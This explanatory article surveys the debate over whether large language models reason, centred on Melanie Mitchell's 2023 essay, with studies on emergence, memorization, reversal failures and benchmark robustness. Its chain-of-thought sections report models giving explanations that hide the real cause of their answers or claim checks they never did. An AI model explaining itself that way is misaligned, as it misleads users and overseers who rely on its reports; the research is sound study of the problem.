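# Melanie Mitchell's essay "Can Large Language Models Reason?" (2023)

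## What does the essay argue, and what debate did it join?

In her September 2023 essay "Can Large Language Models Reason?", Melanie Mitchell asks whether language models solve reasoning problems by general reasoning or by matching patterns from their training text. She published it in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, no later than 12 September, when a blogger quoted its opening in a post with the same title (2023). Mitchell is an American computer scientist and a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. For her doctorate at the University of Michigan, completed in 1990, she built Copycat, a program that makes analogies.

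A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. During training, the network predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. This procedure is not designed to teach reasoning, but by 2022 LLMs were doing well on a number of reasoning benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A benchmark score is the share of problems a model gets right, and its meaning depends on how new the problems are to the model. If the training data contains test problems or close copies of them, which is called data contamination, a high score may reflect only recall. By contrast, an out-of-distribution task is one that is not sufficiently similar to those in the training data.

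Mitchell's evidence comes from GPT-4 and its predecessors. She wrote the essay before reasoning models arrived, which are LLMs trained further to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024.

### The argument

Mitchell treats "reasoning" as an umbrella term for deduction (drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are), induction (generalizing from cases), abduction (inferring the best explanation), analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. Reasoning often involves several inferences in sequence, and people usually take it to require abstraction, so that the ability isn't limited to particular examples. Someone who can reason about addition can add any two numbers, not only 23 and 37, and can soon add in other number bases after learning about them. The procedure in base 9 is the same except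 that the carry comes at nine instead of ten, so 23 + 37 is 61 rather than 60. A person who had only memorized many base-10 sums would probably write 60.

Mitchell considers two explanations for LLMs' correct answers. The models may have acquired general reasoning of this kind, or they may rely on memorization, reusing text or solution patterns from their training data. A stored pattern can fit a problem with new names and numbers, so either explanation could account for correct answers on problems that resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution tasks, which differ from that data, can help distinguish the two, because a general method should still work on them and a stored pattern may not. For Mitchell, whether anyone can trust a model on such tasks therefore depends on which explanation is right. The answer also bears on whether LLMs are an important step toward trustworthy general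 intelligence.

Mitchell begins with the evidence that LLMs can reason. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model worked steps or asks for them, raises scores on many benchmarks, although nobody had settled why. She then asks whether those written steps describe the process that produced the answer, and cites studies in which they did not. She considers memorization as another possible explanation for the models' successes, citing findings that LLMs do better on problems whose terms or numbers are common in the training data. She also discusses counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with a changed rule. GPT-4 did much worse on these than on the originals, though often still better than chance.

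Mitchell concludes that testers have to rule out both data contamination and shortcuts, which are statistical cues that let a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. She had already discussed this point in a column for *Science* on 13 July 2023.

One objection is that people rely on memory too. Psychologists have found that people reason better about familiar situations than unfamiliar ones, and some AI researchers have argued that LLMs show the same pattern. Mitchell accepts the psychologists' finding but answers that humans can, at least in some cases and given time and incentive, reason without regard to content, and that they can adapt what they know to wholly new situations. She wants to compare what humans and LLMs are able to do, so average human performance on an unfamiliar puzzle would not settle the question.

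Mitchell concludes that whether LLMs have general abstract-reasoning capacities, even with the help of prompting tricks or other external aids, "still needs to be systematically demonstrated." She thus puts the burden of proof on those who claim the ability, but she does not say that models cannot reason. Earlier in the essay, she writes that the question is not all-or-nothing and quotes researchers who place memorization and reasoning on a continuum and who found some reasoning that carried over from familiar tasks to altered ones.

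Some readers took the essay as a plain no. The blogger of 12 September recommended it right after writing that equating text prediction with thinking is "clearly wrong". One commenter beneath the essay thanked Mitchell and complained that the public and governments were being "bamboozled" about things the models cannot do. Neither statement follows from what she wrote. Another commenter suggested that by writing intermediate results into its own input, a model can divide a long problem into steps small enough to handle by pattern matching. If that is right, a long enough series of pattern matches might achieve what reasoning does, and reasoning and pattern matching are less opposed as explanations than they look. Mitchell herself drew no firm conclusion from the evidence. In *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (October 2024), she repeated her definition and her account of the stakes and reported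 that there was still no consensus.

### The debate in 2022 and 2023

Before writing the essay, Mitchell and her Santa Fe colleague David Krakauer had surveyed a related dispute over whether LLMs understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, set out arguments for and against without taking a side, and proposed that researchers extend the science of intelligence until it can handle such cases. The first version of the paper dates from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. On reasoning in particular, Huang and Chang's *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the survey Mitchell cites in her essay, found it unclear whether LLMs were actually reasoning. Nature's *ChatGPT broke the Turing test* reported in July 2023 that scientists disagreed.

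Much of the optimism rested on what happened as models grew. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted accuracy against training computation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ FLOPs. Chain-of-thought prompting also beat ordinary prompting only at around 10²³ FLOPs.

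The best argument to draw from this work is that a model's failure at one size is poor evidence that a larger model will fail too. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example in the prompt. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

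In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens (words or pieces of words), the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the scorer gives credit only for a perfect answer. The expected score is then *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises only from 0.1% to about 11%, but a further rise to 0.95 takes it to about 60%, so a steady improvement in the model looks like a sudden jump on a chart.

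Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the right answer, was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was near chance. They still thought the metric was at best a partial explanation for the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct.

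The word "mirage" has caused some confusion. Mitchell's opening contrasts humanlike reasoning with skills that are "a mirage", which suggests the skills don't exist. The separate argument about metrics concerns whether abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably. A model that adds correctly can do so whether it gained the ability suddenly or gradually, and gradual improvement is compatible with both reasoning and memorization.

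In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research made the optimists' boldest claim in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had early access to GPT-4 and judged that one could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete version of a general intelligence. Their best argument against memorization was that GPT-4 managed many tasks they had invented, which its training text was unlikely to contain. One was to draw a unicorn in a programming language for typesetting diagrams. They also reported weaknesses, including that a model producing text word by word has little ability to plan ahead on complex tasks. *UPAR* (2023), which proposes a prompting method, takes up this weakness.

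Konstantine Arkoudas used much the same method but came to the opposite verdict. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), he tested GPT-4 on 21 simple problems, most of them his own and the rest reworded to be less recognizable, and reports that it solved none. Asked to pick two numbers in a range and multiply them, it picked 1405 and 1421 and gave 1,996,025, when the product is 1,996,505. It counted 28 negation signs in front of a formula that had 27, an error that reverses the formula's meaning. Another problem described a woman whose heart rate was measured at 9 a.m. and blood pressure at 7 p.m., and who died at 11 p.m. According to GPT-4's answer, there was no way to tell whether she was alive at noon.

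Arkoudas's most telling case is from elementary logic. If everything that is P is also Q, and an object *a* is not Q, then *a* cannot be P. He asked GPT-4 for an example in which the first two statements hold and *a* is P anyway, which is impossible. GPT-4 gave an example in which P meant "even", Q meant "positive", and *a* was −2. The same output included the fact that even numbers need not be positive, but still treated the first statement as true. When questioned, GPT-4 replied that perhaps no example existed, but when he asked for a proof either way, it produced another faulty example.

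Arkoudas's case rests more on explanations like these than on the wrong answers. He defines reasoning as justifying a conclusion, and he mostly considers deduction, where the standards are clear. He answers the objection that people also make mistakes by distinguishing careless slips from a failure to understand what it means for one statement to follow from another. He thinks a person who kept making these errors under repeated questioning would lack that understanding altogether, whatever they got right elsewhere. This inference seems too strong for a machine, whose abilities need not be linked as a person's are. Arkoudas himself holds that LLMs build genuine abstractions, and he limits his verdict to GPT-4 because he thinks only testing can settle whether a given system can reason. But he and the Microsoft group both wrote their own problems and judged GPT-4's outputs by hand, and they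 reached incompatible conclusions, which gives some support to Mitchell's use of the word "systematically" in her conclusion.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, had a more controlled test. He made his case in a 2023 blog post for the *Communications of the ACM*, cited in Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati's *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), and then in an article, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). In the article, he calls what LLMs do "approximate retrieval". They rebuild a likely completion word by word from what they absorbed in training, without looking anything up exactly. He compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning when it was first asked, but now it mostly reveals who has studied the question banks.

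His group tested the models on Blocks World, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans 30% of the time, more often than earlier models. To find out whether the gain came from planning or from better retrieval, the researchers obscured the names of the actions and objects without changing the problems' structure. GPT-4's performance fell steeply, while ordinary planning software had no trouble. This is the best evidence on the skeptical side, because the new names should not matter to a system that works from the structure. It is not decisive, since people also find problems harder without familiar content, and few humans would match planning software.

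Kambhampati also sets a stricter standard for reasoning than Mitchell does. He counts a clever guess as reasoning only if whoever makes it can establish from first principles that it is correct. His group found that GPT-4's results got worse when it checked its own answers, and he concludes that LLMs are useful for proposing plans that a separate, reliable program then verifies.

These results describe GPT-4 and are now out of date. Reasoning models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts. Kambhampati told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times". He still thinks the models work by approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning,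 but closer to pattern matching.

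## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, looks like a record of how it solved the problem. Faithfulness is the degree to which those steps match how the model actually reached its answer. This differs from accuracy, since writing the steps could help a model answer correctly even if they misdescribe what it does.

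### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) included a few example problems with worked solutions in the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first explains that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Given the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. Given the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and correctly answered 3 + 6 = 9.

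*Can Large Language Models Reason?* notes that writing the examples for such prompts takes effort and often requires already knowing how to solve the problem. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) avoided both drawbacks by leaving out the examples and adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. Once the model had written its steps, they fed them back in a second prompt to get the answer. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the phrase raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. The table gives their figures for GSM8K, a harder set of word problems.

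| Prompt | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | PaLM (540 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 48.7% | 56.9% |

The gains did not extend to every task. On a test of commonsense questions, the phrase lowered the GPT-3 model's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%, and Wei and colleagues found little or no benefit on single-step problems.

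The researchers also tried to find out why the method works. To test whether the extra text helps only by giving the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots before answering. To test whether the steps only help the model recall relevant knowledge, they had it write them after the answer. Neither version did much better than ordinary prompting. They then read 50 chains that had led one model to correct answers and found 48 of them logically and mathematically sound. That is good evidence that the written steps support the answer, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network, and the researchers declined to say whether it was "actually 'reasoning.'"

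### The two studies Mitchell quotes

Mitchell points out that training teaches an LLM to write plausible text but doesn't require it to describe its own workings accurately. She quotes *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who planted a bias in multiple-choice prompts, for instance by reordering the options so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the ordering. Since the bias changed the answers, an explanation that leaves it out is at least missing an important cause.

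The other study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), used ordinary questions. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests and interfered with its chains of thought. First they cut each chain short after every sentence and asked for an answer. On a set of algebra problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model had settled most of those answers before it wrote anything.

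The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's chain of reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model continued from the false figure and arrived at 6%. The options did not include 6%, and the model picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. Here the written steps clearly affected the answer. Across the eight tests, the effect of mistakes varied in much the same way as the effect of cutting the chain short.

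Two further tests checked whether a chain might help for reasons other than its meaning. Replacing the steps with dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording them made almost no difference. So any benefit came neither from hidden computation made possible by the extra length nor from information hidden in the choice of words.

Mitchell quotes the finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models "produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks we study." The researchers measured faithfulness by how often a model's answer changed when it wrote out a chain of reasoning first. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a larger model can answer more of these questions without steps. On addition problems, too, the steps mattered less when the sums were easier. Lanham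 and colleagues note that a chain written after the answer is settled could still be faithful, and that they could not independently observe the model's internal process to check the chain against it.

More recent work supports the explanation from difficulty, that written steps may matter most on problems the model could not easily solve without them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a correct chain, deleted everything after it and made a small 2024 model, Gemma 2, continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The kind of error also differed between the sets, but when the researchers used only numerical errors, hard arithmetic still produced 16 times as many wrong answers as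 GSM8K.

### Reasoning models

Further training has made the chains of reasoning models more useful, but whether it has also made them more faithful depends on the test. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompt and looked at cases where it swayed the model. Barez and colleagues report that in those cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, using different questions, hints and methods of judging. In the same study, switching from one automatic judge to another raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little unless the method is also given.

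Tests with planted hints can also seem designed to trick the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer must be yes, and collected ten responses to each question from 15 models. They flagged a pair if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward yes or no on that type of question, and the errors matched that leaning.

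In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning from which hemisphere each is in. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it again answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, now arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest that the model was already inclined to answer no before it produced an argument.

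The rates were low, particularly for reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini had the highest, at 13.49% of pairs, while DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode had 0.04%, or two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that different wordings may just lead a model to recall different facts. In about half of the flagged pairs, the cited facts changed and the style of argument did not, which fits that explanation. But in a median of 18% of each model's flagged pairs, only the argument changed.

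They also checked correct solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, tested a single example for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upward. The final answer was right, but the solution didn't prove it. Reasoning models made such unsupported claims less often than ordinary models from the same developers. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for spotting bad answers than for confirming good ones.

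Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, asked how much each individual step contributes. Their method is to change the numbers in one step slightly, make the model answer at once, and see how far the probability of its original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered as well, and average the sizes of the two changes:

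score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70 in the first condition and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second, the score is ½ (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15. The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of the decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work.

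Because the model has to answer immediately, an early step that only helps later might get an unfairly low score. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, its accuracy barely fell, but it fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. Many steps are therefore unnecessary, but some are essential, at least in mathematics, the study's main subject.

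Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested whole outputs rather than single steps. They inserted flawed arguments at the start of 12 open reasoning models' reasoning on 7,186 problems, and judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. An output passed only if its reasoning and answer agreed and the inserted argument had changed one of them. A model that kept its correct position despite the flawed argument would therefore fail, although most failures came from mismatches between reasoning and answer. Accuracy was a poor predictor of which outputs passed.

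### The disagreement of July 2026

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine asked Mitchell what researchers know about AI reasoning. She said that writing out reasoning improves a model's results, that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed. The evidence supports all three points, though how much can be removed depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem.

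Kambhampati goes further and argues that the intermediate text makes the model more likely to retrieve something close to a solution, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory, and that what the words mean may be incidental. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) base part of their case on how developers train these models. The model writes steps and an answer, and training makes outputs with correct answers more probable. A program checks the answer, but typically nothing checks the steps. Kambhampati and his colleagues accept that the steps improve performance but object to treating them as evidence of how the model thinks.

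His laboratory's experiments give this some support. Replacing correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not hurt a model's performance on a formal reasoning task, and *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes from such results that the steps need not mean anything to a reader. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on steps from unrelated problems still solved 82% of artificial school-mathematics problems like those in training, though they never wrote a valid chain. However, these experiments used narrow tasks and special training. It is hard to believe that meaning is irrelevant in general, since a false figure in the chain can carry through to the answer, as it did in the television problem.

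Sébastien Bubeck, who led the *Sparks* paper and now works at OpenAI, told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would." He pointed to OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem and said that anyone could read the chain of thought. However, OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another of its models. The proof is strong evidence of what the model can do, but the summary cannot show whether the original steps reflected how the model reached its answer.

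Bubeck also dismissed a well-known report by Apple researchers that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have it. He may be right about those puzzles, but his reply is about accuracy, and a model can become more accurate without its chains becoming more faithful. Outsiders can't easily check the leading models' faithfulness either, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains private. Han and colleagues also found that closed models often don't allow the direct editing their test requires.

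### Why an unfaithful chain can still accompany reasoning

When a model's chain of thought is unfaithful, the written steps don't match the process that produced the answer, but that process might still be another kind of reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum from stored patterns while other parts did the actual addition. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. It had not used that method, but it had still worked out the sum. People can also solve a problem and then give a poor account of how they did it.

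Omitting a reason is also different from inventing one. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied chains that didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. In many of their settings, replacing such a chain with dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases, so the chain had some influence on the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion and the researchers sampled 16 chains, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once. Extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was hidden in the formatting. Some omissions are therefore just incompleteness, though this doesn't justify a chain that supports its answer with invented reasons.

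A model may need its written steps to reach an answer even if they don't describe how it got there. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the steps as a place to store intermediate results, because the model produces text in separate cycles and needs to carry its progress from one to the next. How the model uses the stored text may not match what the text means in English.

Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would not settle Mitchell's question in favor of reasoning. A model could reproduce a memorized solution line by line and take its answer from the last line, in which case the chain would accurately record memorization. Written steps do not guarantee flexibility either. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* notes that GPT-4 did worse on counterfactual tasks whether or not the prompt asked it to think step by step.

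## Does success depend on what the training data contained?

A chain of thought may not reveal whether a model memorized a solution, so researchers can also look at the training data. A model with a general method for multiplication should do about as well with 23 as with 24, however often each number appeared in training, while a model that relies on memorization should do worse with the rarer one.

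### Numbers, programming problems and partial patterns

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, so Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three smaller models whose 800-gigabyte training collection was public. They counted how often each number appeared in it, then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples. The first number was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers, and then calculated a performance gap:

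gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

Given two examples, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems that began with the most common numbers than on those that began with the rarest, though even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the data. It must therefore have solved at least 77.6% of the first group and at most 22.4% of the second. The gap grew to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer. One would expect this increase if the model had memorized written-out products.

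The results were different on other tasks. On addition, the model scored 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. On converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it scored 99.6% after eight examples and the gap disappeared. The model seems to have had a general rule for this conversion but something much less consistent for another task.

Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply as well as more familiar, so the gap could come from either or both. Mitchell goes further when she writes that these models appear to lack a general ability for arithmetic. Her description fits the multiplication results better than the other results.

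In her starkest example, Horace He, whom she describes as an undergraduate researcher at Cornell, reported on Twitter that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff and 0 out of 10 published afterward. Luck is a poor explanation, because if the date made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be 1 in 184,756. But the sample is too small to give precise rates, since a model that solves 75% of such problems would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 tries. The counts also don't show whether the newer problems were equally hard. They are good evidence that GPT-4's score on old problems overstated its ability, but only weakly suggest that it could not solve new ones at all.

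The second conclusion would be wrong about current models. Quanta Magazine reports that AI agents have transformed software engineering since the fall of 2025. Much of that work involves code that did not exist when the models were trained. Ordinary software usually checks these agents' output, but GPT-4 had no such check in this test.

A model can memorize parts of a problem rather than the whole. Mitchell also quotes a warning about shortcuts from *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues broke problems such as long multiplication into steps. They traced the models' successes to partial patterns that also occurred in training. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can learn to get it right without learning to multiply. On this account, a model can solve a new problem if the parts are familiar, but it becomes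 less reliable as the combinations get longer or rarer.

### Two reversal results

Readers often link Mitchell's essay with two other findings from 2023 that it doesn't discuss. One was posted later that September, after the essay came out. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer questions that require "B is A".

The researchers invented facts about fictitious people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each. When the description came before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model produced the description from the name 50.0% of the time and the name from the description 0.0%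 of the time. In that last case, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time. When given the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The 33% covers only the pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so the asymmetry is larger than the two percentages suggest.

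The reversal curse is a failure to store facts in a usable form, and it is weaker evidence about reasoning than its name implies. When the prompt itself contained "A is B", GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A". Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes what the network stores about A, because the network has to predict B from A, but doesn't require any change to what it stores about B. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backward, though the researchers knew of no human effect this stark.

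Later work supports an explanation based on training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, against 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts are rare. Adding reversed text to the training, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. These experiments predate the current models, whose developers keep much of their training secret, so the percentages should not be applied to them. A model can probably still use a fact more flexibly when the fact is in the prompt than when the model has to recall it from training.

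The other finding is from *Embers of Autoregression*, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, which Mitchell discussed in her 2024 sequel, *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*. The task was to reverse a list of words. Some lists turned into a sensible sentence, such as "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", and others into nonsense. The procedure is identical in both cases, but GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 53% when it was not. The "embers" in the title are the lasting traces of training a model to predict the next word. GPT-4 was doing more than completing familiar sentences, since it correctly reversed about half the lists with improbable answers, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was.

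### Ciphers and school mathematics

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of two, "jazz" becomes "lcbb". Every shift follows the same rule, but a shift of 13, known as Rot-13, is far more common online than the others because people use it to hide spoilers in puzzle forums. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did substantially better on Rot-13 than on Rot-12. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 does better with common number bases than with rare ones.

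Mitchell also describes a follow-up study by Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy, which used the pattern of errors to distinguish four ways a model might solve these ciphers. GPT-4, Claude 3.0 and Llama 3.1 scored close to zero on most shifts without written steps, but GPT-4 reached 32% when written steps were included.

| How the model might work | Predicted accuracy | Did the models fit? |
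|---|---|---|
| It repeats memorized patterns | Highest on Rot-13 | Yes |
| It favors probable text | Higher when the answer is a likely sentence | Yes |
| It follows the rule exactly | 100% on every shift | No |
| It follows the rule but sometimes slips | Lower when more steps are needed | Yes |

The last row explains why Claude 3.0's accuracy was relatively high for both very small and very large shifts. A shift of 25 is the same as one step in the opposite direction, so a model that counts through the alphabet should find both extremes easiest. Accuracy also peaked at 13. This pattern is more informative than a single score because it shows both memorization and an imperfect general procedure in the same answers. The evidence covers only one task, as Mitchell notes, and only models that predate reasoning training.

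The third study in her sequel, Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), attracted the most attention. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took school mathematics problems from GSM8K, on which GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored around 95%, and changed the names and numbers. Every model's accuracy fell, though only slightly for the best ones. They then added a remark meant to be irrelevant, for example that some of the fruit being counted was unusually small. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models lost up to 65 percentage points. They concluded that LLMs are significantly limited in genuine mathematical reasoning.

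Critics called the conclusion too strong and suggested that better prompts might solve the problem. Mitchell answered that when models did well on the original benchmark without special prompts, many people took this as proof of reasoning and did not ask for tests of robustness. Others pointed out that the Apple team had not tested people. Mitchell guessed that many people would also stumble, but believed they could overcome the distraction by thinking carefully.

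A retest in March 2026 raised a more basic doubt about the questions themselves. Apple had not released its problems with added remarks, so the retest used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Across all 945 usable problems, accuracy dropped by almost the same amount as in Apple's test. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One failed because it mentioned that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been ruled two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 clear problems, accuracy fell by no more than two points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

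GPT-4o was the strongest model in Apple's study and the only one of these three that Apple had tested. Its large drop disappeared once the ambiguous remarks were removed, so unclear questions probably caused much of the original drop. However, a language model filtered the remarks for clarity, and it may have discarded some that would confuse language models but not a careful person. For example, it rejected a remark that an item had cost €12 the month before, which most people would ignore. A second model kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

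Some reasoning models can still have trouble when only the numbers in a problem change. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used this problem: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In 60 attempts at each of four versions with different numbers, GPT-4 was almost always wrong on one version and almost always right on another. Models didn't have this trouble with control questions about the same family, such as how many girls it has, so they could read the numbers and do the addition.

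The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025, did clearly better than ordinary LLMs, but their accuracy also varied widely between versions of problems in this family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed differently on versions of the puzzle that were public before its release than on later ones, which the researchers took as a sign of contamination. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero before training on such problems and performed strongly afterward.

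### Open problems

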